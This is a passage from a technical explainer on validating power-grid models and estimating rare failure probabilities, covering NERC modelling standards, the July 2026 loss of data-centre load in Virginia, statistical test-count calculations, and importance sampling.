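An acceptance limit of "within 1 percent of the measured frequency" would have been useless here, because even a model in which the frequency stayed at 60.00 hertz would have been within 1 percent of the measured 59.45. The operator would do better to base the limit on the decision the model has to support. To treat a simulated minimum of 59.55 hertz as evidence that relays set at 59.50 will not operate, it needs a model with an error below 0.05 hertz. If the model has already been wrong by 0.10 hertz, the operator should require a simulated minimum of at least 59.60, and probably more, because one event is unlikely to have revealed the model's largest error.

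The engineers now have to correct the model, but they cannot work out how from the minimum frequency alone. In the simulation, the frequency falls by 0.9 hertz per second until the controller acts after half a second. The real controller may have acted late, or it may have acted on time while the frequency fell faster because the generators' inertia constant was about 3.3 seconds rather than the model's 4 seconds.

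| Correction | Frequency falls by | Controller acts after | Minimum | Time from 59.50 to 59.0 hertz if the controller fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later action | 0.9 hertz per second | 0.61 seconds | 59.45 hertz | 0.56 seconds |
| Less inertia | 1.1 hertz per second | 0.50 seconds | 59.45 hertz | 0.45 seconds |

Both corrected models match the recorded minimum. They differ on how long the backup relays have before the neighbouring utilities start to disconnect their own customers at 59.0 hertz, and on whether the controller acted within the promised half-second. The slope of the recorded curve during that half-second would show which model is right, provided the recorder took enough readings.

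### Small disturbances and large ones

Most recordings are of small disturbances, since large ones are rare. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, accepts fairly small ones for checking how a plant responds to changes in frequency. The August 2025 draft of its standard MOD-026-2, *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025), sets the minimum dip at 0.04 hertz on the grid that covers the east of the continent, 0.08 hertz in Texas and the west, and 0.30 hertz in Quebec. The invented dip of 0.55 hertz is almost fourteen times the eastern minimum.

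A model that fits a frequency dip of 0.04 hertz may be badly wrong for a dip of 0.55 hertz. For example, a power station might raise its output by 20 megawatts when the frequency dips by 0.04 hertz, but have only 60 megawatts to spare. A model that omits this limit would match a recording of the small dip perfectly, but for the larger dip it would predict an extra 275 megawatts, more than four times what the station could supply.

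Protective functions are even harder to validate, because they do nothing until they reach a threshold. As long as the voltage stays above 90 percent of normal, an inverter that shuts off below that level behaves exactly like one that never shuts off, and even a thousand recordings of such events would not reveal the difference. Other functions depend on the sequence of events. A data centre's power supply might tolerate two voltage dips within a minute and switch to backup generators on the third, and a recording of a single dip would not show this.

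Agreement on small disturbances is still useful because it shows that the model has the ordinary controls about right. A model that fails this check is not worth pursuing. For large disturbances, engineers have to rely more on verified protection settings, tests of individual devices, and the few large events on record.

### Why solar plants changed the rules

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter turns into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many wind turbines also connect through similar power electronics. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC in the United States, addressed problems with such plants in Order No. 901 of 2023. According to FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), which summarises the reasoning behind Order 901, most installed inverters follow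 the grid's voltage and react almost instantly when it changes. Their owners had not always configured them to support the grid during a disturbance, so some cut their output, stopped for a moment or disconnected. Order 901 cited twelve NERC reports on how these plants had behaved.

In one of the best-known cases, a wildfire in southern California in August 2016 caused a short circuit on a transmission line, and about 1,200 megawatts of solar generation dropped out. Many of the inverters had wrongly calculated a steep fall in frequency from the distorted voltage, although the grid's real frequency was close to normal.

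The older plant standards, MOD-026-1 and MOD-027-1, dealt mainly with how a plant regulates its voltage and power output, so they could easily miss this kind of behaviour. A solar plant could match its model closely through a small change in voltage and still shut off in a deeper one, because the check had not covered the shut-off threshold.

The type of model was also a limitation. Planners mostly use positive-sequence models, which treat the grid's three phases as balanced and leave out the detailed shape of the voltage wave. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model calculates the wave on each phase in much shorter time steps, so unlike a positive-sequence model, it can reproduce a failure in which an inverter measures a distorted wave incorrectly.

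In Order 901, FERC told NERC to write standards on data sharing, model validation, studies and performance for inverter-based plants. It wanted owners of the larger plants to install disturbance recorders, and planners and operators to use the recordings to validate the plants' models. It also wanted a uniform verification process for all types of generator, and whole-system models to be compared with the grid's actual behavior.

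### MOD-026-2 and MOD-033-3

FERC approved the resulting standards on February 19, 2026, along with official definitions of model validation and model verification. Validation is defined as the familiar comparison with measurements. The definition of verification is looser than step 1 of the procedure above because it calls for a review of documents rather than an inspection of the equipment.

If a technician enters the wrong threshold into a relay but the paperwork shows the right one, a review of the paperwork would miss the error. Reading the settings from the relay itself would catch it, and a recording of a disturbance large enough to make the relay act might also catch it.

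MOD-026-2 covers individual facilities, including power plants, high-voltage direct-current links and equipment that supports the grid's voltage. The draft sets out each party's responsibilities, and FERC's description of the approved version matches it on the main points.

1. The transmission planner and its planning coordinator, the organisation responsible for the wider area's planning models, publish their requirements for models.
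2. The owner submits a positive-sequence model of the equipment in service, with evidence of verification and validation. If it cannot verify a setting, it has to explain why in writing.
3. For validation, the owner compares the model with a staged test or a real disturbance. One comparison covers voltage and the other covers power or frequency.
4. Owners of inverter-based plants and some other equipment also submit an EMT model that includes the protective functions.
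5. The planner has 90 days to accept the models or reject them with reasons. An owner whose model the planner rejects has another 90 days to correct it or defend it.

The draft leaves any further acceptance criteria to each planner and its coordinator. Owners can at least see the requirements beforehand, but two planners might judge the same model differently.

NERC's draft addresses large disturbances through two additional comparisons for inverter-based plants. In the first, the owner compares a single inverter, or a group that connects as one unit, with its EMT model. The manufacturer can do the testing in a factory or by connecting the real control hardware to a simulation. If the owner cannot obtain results, it may record the reason instead. In the second, the owner compares the plant's positive-sequence model with its EMT model. This is not model validation by NERC's definition, because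 it compares two models. If both models omit the same protective function, the comparison will not reveal the error.

Owners must also submit updated models within 180 days of a change in hardware, software or settings that affects how the plant responds. A planner could therefore be using an outdated model for almost six months. Anyone who uses a study based on the model to support a containment claim should ask for the date of the last such change.

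MOD-033-3 requires each planning coordinator to compare its model of the whole system with the real grid at least once every 24 months, both for steady power flows and for a local disturbance. Transmission operators and the organisations that supervise them must supply the recordings. The comparison can reveal errors in how the model represents the plants' effects on one another, but errors in the plant models can cancel out, so it cannot replace the checks on individual plants. A local disturbance every two years is also a small sample, and it may well be mild. The duties under both standards begin on the dates in NERC's implementation plans, which FERC approved at the same time.

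### The dispute over old plants

Six grid operators, including PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, supported MOD-026-2 but objected to one exemption. It excuses owners from supplying an EMT model for a "legacy" plant if the plant's manufacturer no longer supports one. Legacy plants are those that enter commercial operation before the standard takes effect, and the operators feared that these would include plants still waiting for a connection. They argued that planners know far less about a plant than its owner does, and that positive-sequence models alone are inadequate where inverters supply much of the power.

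NERC replied that owners without a manufacturer's model would have to build one from extensive tests. This would mean deliberately stressing the plant to find out when it misbehaved, which could endanger the grid. A planner could instead use a generic EMT model with settings from a similar plant. NERC also expected the number of exempt plants to shrink. FERC sided with NERC, noting that the exemption should have a limited effect and that owners must document the lack of support.

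The danger of stress tests is a real obstacle, but the suggested substitute, a generic model with another plant's settings, is weak. It does not meet NERC's definition of verification, which concerns the design and settings of the plant in question. It may be better than nothing for a rough study, but it would be poor evidence that this plant will stay connected during a short circuit.

### Data centres that left the grid

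The standards for plant models apply to generators and transmission equipment, but large consumers can cause the same trouble. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion, on a case in northern Virginia. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its sleeve and caused a short circuit. The relays and breakers disconnected the line within two to three cycles, or at most a twentieth of a second, as they should have. Data centres nevertheless switched to their own backup generators, which removed about 3,800 megawatts of consumption from the grid.

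It was the largest such loss PJM has had. According to PJM, two earlier losses in the same area, on July 10, 2024, and February 17, 2025, were about 1,500 megawatts each.

Published figures for the 2026 event vary. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) gives 3,000 megawatts, and *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) gives "more than 3 GW". The measurements Wharton presented explain most of the difference.

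| Measurement | Megawatts |
| --- | --- |
| First wave of data centres to leave | 2,970 |
| Second wave | 1,099 |
| Fall in consumption across PJM, from 99,984 to 96,205 | 3,779 |
| Fall in consumption in Dominion's zone, from 17,448 to 13,579 | 3,869 |

The lower figure is probably an early estimate or the first wave alone, and 3,800 megawatts is the better figure for the whole event. The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, which is more than either total, possibly because some consumption returned between the waves or because the measurements were taken at different times.

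The reported times also do not quite match. PJM's data show the whole drop by 7:56:45, but Dominion's timeline puts the second wave at 7:57:40. An engineer would have to reconcile these times before replaying the event.

The cause of the second wave also matters when validating a model. PJM attributes it to high voltage. When a lot of consumption disappears, the voltage rises, and the capacitor banks that had been supporting it push it higher until they are disconnected. But the line's breakers had also been reclosing automatically, which utilities have them do because most short circuits on overhead lines clear by themselves. This one did not, so each attempt produced another short circuit and another voltage dip. Dominion's timeline shows attempts 15 and 10 seconds before the second wave, and Dominion notes that data centres left during the reclosing. Disconnecting the capacitors sooner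 might have kept some data centres on the grid if high voltage was the cause, while fewer attempts to reclose might have done so if the cause was repeated dips. An operator could not determine which change to make from a model that reproduced only the total loss.

The grid was not seriously harmed. Its frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes (the standard allows thirty), and the data centres reconnected within half an hour. But they had made up more than a fifth of consumption in Dominion's zone, and a study that treated them as ordinary customers would have predicted that nearly all of them would stay connected.

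NERC surveyed the industry and found that modelling tools could not predict how 77 percent of operating data centre load (25,504 of 33,282 megawatts) would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. Without a usable model, a grid operator does not know how large a sudden loss of load to prepare for. It can hold more generators ready to cut their output, restrict new connections or accept a risk it cannot estimate.

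Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centres were "too sensitive" and should not disconnect for a short circuit that the breakers had cleared normally. He compared them with wind and solar inverters whose settings had earlier caused similar trouble. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, had told SAN in May that NERC's guidance should reflect the technical limits of data centre equipment and not single out one industry. Its members have a reason for cautious settings, since switching to backup power protects the computers. A data centre owner could fairly say that the July event was contained because it was kept out of the building, while PJM was dealing with the effects outside.

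### The alert of May 2026

NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest, eleven weeks before the Virginia event. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) calls for seven actions on "computational loads", which include data centres and cryptocurrency mines.

1. Planners list the modelling data they need from each site, such as when it switches to backup power and when it returns. Transmission owners make the list part of their connection requirements.
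2. Planners study how much more of this load an area can take, and which faults could make a harmful amount of it leave at once.
3. Planning coordinators treat growth, changed settings or a new use of a site as reasons to review the earlier studies.
4. Transmission owners set up a commissioning process, which includes verifying and validating the model of the site as built.
5. Planners and transmission owners correct weaknesses on the grid's side so that normally cleared faults do not cut off these customers.
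6. Transmission owners install or gain access to fault recorders at the sites.
7. Grid operators set up direct communication with the sites and send instructions to prevent emergencies.

Any model validation requires the sixth action, because without a recording there is nothing to compare the model with. The fourth action includes, where possible, a test that moves the voltage at the site 10 percent above and below normal. This helps find sites with very sensitive settings, but a nearby short circuit can pull the voltage down much further, so a site that passes might still disconnect from the grid in a real fault.

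The fifth action is limited because NERC excludes customer-initiated reductions from the losses that planners should prevent. The Virginia data centres switched over by themselves, so for events like that one, the action only involves examining the sites' protection settings and working with their owners on improvements "where possible".

The alert also has little legal force. It went to planners, transmission owners and grid operators, who had to acknowledge it by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3. They did not have to take any of the seven actions, and NERC cannot penalise them for declining. Data centres did not have to respond, because they were not on NERC's register and its standards did not apply to them.

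### The move to binding rules

FERC has since started to close that gap. On July 16, six days before the Virginia event, it ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for computational loads by the end of the year, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). NERC must also propose rules for registering the owners and operators of these loads, and FERC (2026) wants a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027.

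NERC (2026) took comments until September 18 on three proposed standards, covering studies and modelling data, operational data and communications, and protection and disturbance monitoring. NERC (2026) told planners in Texas that the first borrows from existing standards, including MOD-026, and leaves out technical details that are still changing or may differ by region. The proposals had passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would apply to loads of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. In May, NERC had been considering thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts. Planners will still need models of the smaller sites, because fifty 40-megawatt sites with the same settings could take 2,000 megawatts of load off the grid at once.

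The first group of standards will improve the data but will not require data centres to stay connected through a voltage dip. PJM expects NERC to add such ride-through requirements in 2027, but did not wait for them. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. PJM's include ride-through provisions for large computational loads, which it justified by pointing to the July event (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, 2026). If FERC accepts these provisions, some data centres will have to change settings that planners have only begun to collect, and the planners will have to verify their models again.

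## Working out how many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose the operator of the example grid now has a model it trusts. It can simulate the loss of a 1,200-megawatt station as often as it likes, with or without the real controller connected to the simulation. It still has to decide how many successful tests would support the claim that no more than 1 such loss in 1,000 affects customers outside the region.

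### From 999 in 1,000 to 2,995 tests

Let p be the probability that a failure escapes containment on one demand. The probability of n contained failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.001, 100 tests would all succeed about 90 percent of the time, and they would succeed almost as often if p were 0.002. A hundred clean tests are therefore poor evidence for the claim. The operator wants n to be so large that a controller that breaks the claim would be unlikely to pass. For 95 percent confidence it sets the chance of a pass at 5 percent, so that

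(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − confidence

and, taking logarithms,

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

With p at 0.001, this gives 2,995 tests without an escape for 95 percent confidence and 4,603 for 99 percent. Engineers often use 3/p for the 95 percent figure because ln 0.05 is close to −3. At a minute per simulated test, 2,995 tests take about two days. Waiting for the same number of real demands, which come once in five years, would take about 15,000 years. Importance sampling can reduce the number of simulations, as DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains.

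If one test ends in an escape, the operator has to add the probability of exactly one escape, n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the probability of none. With p at 0.001, the total falls to 5 percent at about 4,740 tests. This figure holds only if the operator commits to 4,740 tests before seeing any results. If it would stop after 2,995 clean tests and otherwise continue to 4,740, the same controller gets two chances to pass and passes about 7.6 percent of the time.

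A controller that meets the claim can also fail the test. If p is 0.0005, half the claimed limit, the chance of at least one escape in 2,995 tests is still 78 percent. Even at 0.0001 the chance is 26 percent. To be likely to pass a test that allows no escapes, an operator needs a controller much better than the claim requires.

Real service gives far weaker evidence. If the controller faces two losses in ten years and contains both, the operator can say with 95 percent confidence only that p is below 0.78. After thirty years and six contained losses, the upper limit is still 0.39.

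### How the assumptions break

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, the demands are realistic, the controller stays the same and every verdict is correct.

The tests are not independent if the engineers reach 2,995 by running about 300 different losses ten times each. Software usually gives the same result for the same input, so the repeats add almost nothing, and 300 tests without a failure only support a limit of about 1 in 100. A controller may also carry state over from one test to the next, such as a memory that slowly fills up. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, therefore want evidence that the software starts each demand from a known state. Their example of software that does not is the Linux kernel, which deliberately leaves some memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers.

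Even thousands of tests can miss a fault if the demands they simulate are unrealistic. Suppose the controller fails only on windy nights, in 1 of every 50 losses, and a tenth of all losses happen on such nights. Then p is 0.002, twice the limit. If only 1 percent of the tests simulate a windy night, the controller has a 55 percent chance of passing all 2,995. If 10 percent do, its chance is about 1 in 400.

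Sometimes nobody knows that a condition matters. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who assured their assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

An update breaks the third assumption because the earlier tests were of different software. After a failed test, engineers may be tempted to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite a more cautious rule, published by Littlewood and Wright in 1997, under which engineers keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. In one example, a claim that requires 4,602 demands if none fails requires 9,229 in total if one does.

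Wrong verdicts also affect how many tests are needed. If the test set-up misses half of all escapes, the operator needs 5,990 clean results for the same confidence. The set-up could easily miss that many if each simulation stopped after one minute, because a line to a neighbouring region might overload and trip ten minutes later.

### Rates that testing cannot reach

For some controllers, the required testing would take too long even if every assumption held. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once the average wait would still be 114 years. Showing with 95 percent confidence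 that a system meets a looser target of one failure in a billion hours would require 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years with one copy.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the faults that testers have already removed. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those faults.

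The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and then multiply the versions' failure probabilities. This assumes that the versions fail independently, which Butler and Finelli argue no experiment could establish at such low rates. The operator of the example grid faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It could show with 299 clean tests that the controller fails in fewer than 1 loss in 100, and with 29 that the relays fail in fewer than 1 in 10. Together these are almost 90 percent fewer than the 2,995 tests otherwise needed, but testing the controller and relays separately would never reveal that both depend on one battery.

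Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and whose inputs engineers can test quickly. Testing can then establish even very low failure rates. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their estimated testing time falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second to 32 years at one an hour, and to 16 days at one a month. They set such systems aside because these are not usually real-time systems.

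The invented controller seems to fit the exception, since it faces one demand in five years and a test takes a minute. But it also has to leave customers connected when no station has dropped out. If it checks its signals ten times a second, it makes about 1.6 billion decisions not to act between one demand and the next. The 2,995 simulated losses are no evidence about those decisions. A claim about false disconnections needs its own limit, expressed per hour, and the sums then look more like Butler and Finelli's. (Whether analysis can make up for the missing hours is a separate argument.)

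Driving is also continuous. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US traffic had 1.09 deaths and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported crashes |
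| --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 1.6 million |
| The vehicles' own rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent below the human one, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. It could cover the 1.6 million miles needed for crashes in a month. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in about seven weeks, but a company with that many cars on the road has probably already released them, so the public would share the risk of the test.

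The mileage figures also depend on where the cars drive. Another engineer calculated on a mailing list that about a million miles would be enough to assess crash rates. Martyn Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars would have to meet the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often. A million miles driven only on dry suburban roads would not meet that requirement.

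### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long a clean record is likely to continue. Suppose an observer has no other information and treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 50 percent chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. For a 99 percent chance, its failure-free record has to be 99 times as long as the period ahead.

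The equivalent formula for demands is (k + 1) / (k + m + 1), which gives the chance of containing the next m demands after k successes and no failures. After two contained losses, the invented controller has a one-in-three chance of containing the next six, or roughly thirty years' worth. This is probably too pessimistic, because the formula treats every value of p as equally likely before the first demand, so a controller that fails nine times out of ten is as plausible as one that almost never fails. The operator's engineers know more than that, because they have reviewed the design and tested the parts.

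### Counting earlier evidence

Bayesian inference lets assessors use what they already know by describing their uncertainty about p before the tests as a probability distribution, called the prior. Updating the prior with the test results gives the probability that the claim is true. Ordinary 95 percent confidence only limits how often a bad controller would pass, but people often take it to mean the probability that the claim is true. Ladkin and Littlewood, for example, explain it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim holds, which is correct only given a suitable prior.

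Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution for the failure probability p, but an engineer might defend a single statement such as "I am 90 percent sure that p is at most 0.0001". Conservative Bayesian inference needs only that statement. Of all the priors consistent with it, the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after testing.

For a run of clean tests, this worst-case prior has just two points. It puts 90 percent of the probability at exactly 0.0001, the highest value the statement allows. The other 10 percent goes just above 0.001, where the controller breaks the claim by the smallest possible margin and clean tests are least able to expose it. After n clean tests, the probability that the claim is true is at least

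θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the earlier confidence (here 0.9), ε the value it refers to (0.0001) and p the limit in the claim (0.001). To reach 95 percent, the operator needs the following numbers of tests.

| Earlier confidence that p is at most 0.0001 | Clean tests needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

With 90 percent prior confidence, the operator needs little more than a quarter of the 2,995 tests. With 10 percent, it needs almost twice the 2,995. In the last row, an engineer who starts at 95 percent needs no tests, which is why critics say the prior determines the conclusion. Moving from 80 to 90 percent reduces the number of tests by 901, and few engineers could explain why they chose one figure over the other.

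In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. They imagined a company that was 90 percent sure, before any road tests, that its cars were at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The company would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. If it were 10 percent sure at the start, it would need 476 million.

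The advantage disappears once people have died. In an example with 43 deaths and a limit 20 percent below the human rate, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles even if the company was 90 percent confident beforehand, while the classical calculation requires 5 billion. No number of miles without a death can support a stricter limit than the one in the company's original belief.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the earlier confidence on the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults over long service. They think engineers could reasonably argue for a belief of this form, though not necessarily at the level in their example. That reservation is important because being 100 times safer than a human driver means about one death in 9 billion miles, and it is hard to see which earlier vehicles could have a record that supports 90 percent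 confidence in that.

They also calculated how many more miles a company needs to drive if it updates its software after 69 million clean miles. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. If it is 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million, and if it is 80 percent sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed for the old version because the company started with a strong belief that the old version was safe, and has only a weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse.

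Salako and Muhammad showed that the number of tests needed depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Under a uniform prior, under which every value of p is equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough to give a 99 percent chance that the next 46 will also succeed. They then kept only the prior's probabilities that p lies below 1 in a million, above 1 in 10,000 or in between, and took the worst case consistent with those three probabilities. The requirement rose to 46,861. For some choices of these ranges, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

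In these examples, strong earlier evidence reduces the number of tests needed, while the method's caution increases it. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the partial prior strongly influences the result when the target is very demanding. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one of Zhao's co-authors likewise says that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

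The objection is therefore sound, but the method is still useful. It gives a reviewer one explicit statement to challenge, such as the 90 percent figure, whereas a complete prior curve can hide dozens of assumptions. A reviewer who accepts only 50 percent can look up the new number of tests in the table.

### IEC 61508 and past service

Engineers often take their target from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a failure limit ten times stricter than the level below. The limits are set per demand for functions that have to act no more than about once a year, and per hour for functions that act more often or continuously. Level 3, for example, covers failure probabilities from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 per demand. Ladkin and Littlewood give the failure-free record needed to support each limit with 95 percent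 confidence.

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 30 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 300 | Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Below 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

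The hypothetical claim of 1 in 1,000 is at the upper limit of level 3. The controller alone, at 1 in 100, is on the boundary between levels 1 and 2.

The standard recommends development methods for each level but does not require developers to show that their software meets the number. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which anyone has demonstrated this adequately, though they think such demonstrations should be routine. Ashmore (2014), however, finds in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably impractical in others, so standards are unlikely to demand it. He also warns that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

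Many developers would like to use past service in place of tests. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an existing operating system in a level 3 application and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. Although that is more than twice the 46 million hours needed for 99 percent confidence, Ladkin and Littlewood reject the argument. An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so one trial is a complete run from start-up to shut-down. Almost no run repeats an earlier one, and the client has no practical way to show that future runs will follow the same pattern as past ones.

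They would count past service only with evidence that the pattern of inputs will be identical, the software starts each demand from a known state, its probability of failure is constant and the logs include every failure. They justify requiring an identical pattern with the example of software that has a hidden maintenance mode. If the new application occasionally sends the combination of inputs that switches this mode on, the software will fail in a way that does not appear in the old records.

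The word is stricter than the mathematics requires. If 1 future demand in 10,000 is of a kind missing from the records, p can rise by at most 0.0001, and a claim of 1 in 1,000 could still hold if it had some margin. If 1 demand in 100 is new, the old record can no longer support the claim.

Protective functions that return to the same initial state after every demand have the best chance of meeting these conditions. The example grid's backup relays might qualify. If 500 utilities had installed the same relays and each had faced six demands, the pooled record would contain 3,000 demands, more than any single utility could collect. But the operator would have to know about every time a relay should have acted and did not, and show that relays set to other frequencies on other grids faced the same kinds of disturbance.

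## Finding rare failures in simulation

In a simulation, the operator of the example grid can choose which losses to study. Its engineers can search for cases where a slow signal coincides with a windy night instead of waiting for one to happen, but the conclusions they can draw depend on what they searched for.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the probability

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate three tasks. Falsification means finding any disturbance that makes the system fail. Most-likely-failure analysis means finding the most probable disturbance that does so. Failure probability estimation means estimating how often the system fails when disturbances occur at their real rates.

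Supporting the claim that no more than 1 loss in 1,000 escapes the region requires a probability estimate. Falsification is a good way to find defects, and it can refute a claim that no failure will ever escape. But a single simulated escape is compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Engineers can use the most likely failure to decide what to fix first, and sometimes to refute the claim. If a stuck breaker is enough to cause an escape and breakers stick in 1 loss out of 400, the claim is false. But if the most likely failure occurs in only 1 loss out of 10,000, the claim may still be false, because fifty different failures, each that likely, would add up to 1 in 200.

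### Why plain random simulation is slow

The simplest way to estimate the probability is to draw the conditions for each run at random, as often as they occur in reality, and count the escapes. With n runs and a true probability p, the standard error as a fraction of p is

√((1 − p) / (n × p))

To get this down to 10 percent when p is 0.001, the engineers need about 100,000 runs. Only about 100 of these end in an escape, and the precision comes almost entirely from that number. (The 2,995 clean tests calculated earlier can show that p is below a limit, but not how large it is.)

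At a minute per run, 100,000 runs take 69 days. Detailed models are slower. *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) reports that an electromagnetic transient simulation of a 240-bus model of the western North American grid takes about half a minute of computing per simulated second. If each run covers ten seconds, 100,000 runs take almost a year, and the grid changes during that time.

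### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means simulating rare conditions more often than they occur and correcting the result by weighting. Let f(x) be the probability density of a disturbance x in reality, and let I(x) be 1 if the failure escapes and 0 if it does not. Then

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx

The engineers choose another density, g(x), that makes escapes more common. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves p unchanged:

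p = ∫ I(x) [f(x) / g(x)] g(x) dx

The right-hand side is the average of I(x) f(x)/g(x) over disturbances drawn from g. The engineers therefore draw n disturbances from g, simulate each one and calculate

estimate = (1/n) × Σ I(xₖ) w(xₖ), with w(x) = f(x) / g(x)

The weight w is how common a disturbance is in reality divided by how common it is in the simulations. The estimate is correct on average as long as every disturbance that causes an escape has some chance of being drawn from g.

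Suppose the invented controller uses a forecast of consumption to decide which customers to disconnect. Let x be the amount by which their actual consumption falls short of the forecast, measured in standard deviations, and let it follow a standard normal distribution. If x exceeds 3.09, which has a probability of 0.001, the controller disconnects too little load and the failure is not contained.

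The engineers now draw x from a normal distribution centred on 3.09, with the same spread. The weight becomes

w(x) = exp(3.09²/2 − 3.09x)

About half the runs end in an escape, but an escape at exactly 3.09 counts as only 1/118 and one at 4 as about 1/2,000. The variance of a single weighted run, divided by p², is about 3.5, compared with 999 for a plain run, so the engineers need 3.5 / 0.1², or about 350 runs, for a standard error of 10 percent.

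This saving depends on f being right. Suppose the engineers estimated the forecast error from a few mild months, and its true standard deviation is 1.2 on the same scale. The threshold is then 3.09 / 1.2 = 2.575 standard deviations away, and the failure probability is about 0.005, five times their estimate. The engineers would not discover the mistake by adding runs. With 100,000 weighted runs, they would still report 0.001, with a standard error of 0.6 percent of that estimate.

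The engineers can find out how much the assumption matters without running more simulations. Whether a given x causes an escape does not depend on f, so they can keep the same 350 runs, recalculate the weights for a standard deviation of 1.2, and get an estimate of about 0.005 with similar precision. A reviewer should ask for this recalculation. To learn which standard deviation is correct, the engineers need measurements, just as they do to validate the simulator.

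Importance sampling can also fail when f is correct. Suppose a failure also escapes at the other extreme, when consumption exceeds the forecast by 3.09 standard deviations, because the controller disconnects too much and the surplus overloads the lines to the neighbours. The true probability is then 0.002. Sampling around +3.09 produces such a case about once in 3 billion runs, so the engineers will almost certainly still report 0.001. If one did appear, its weight would be over a million.

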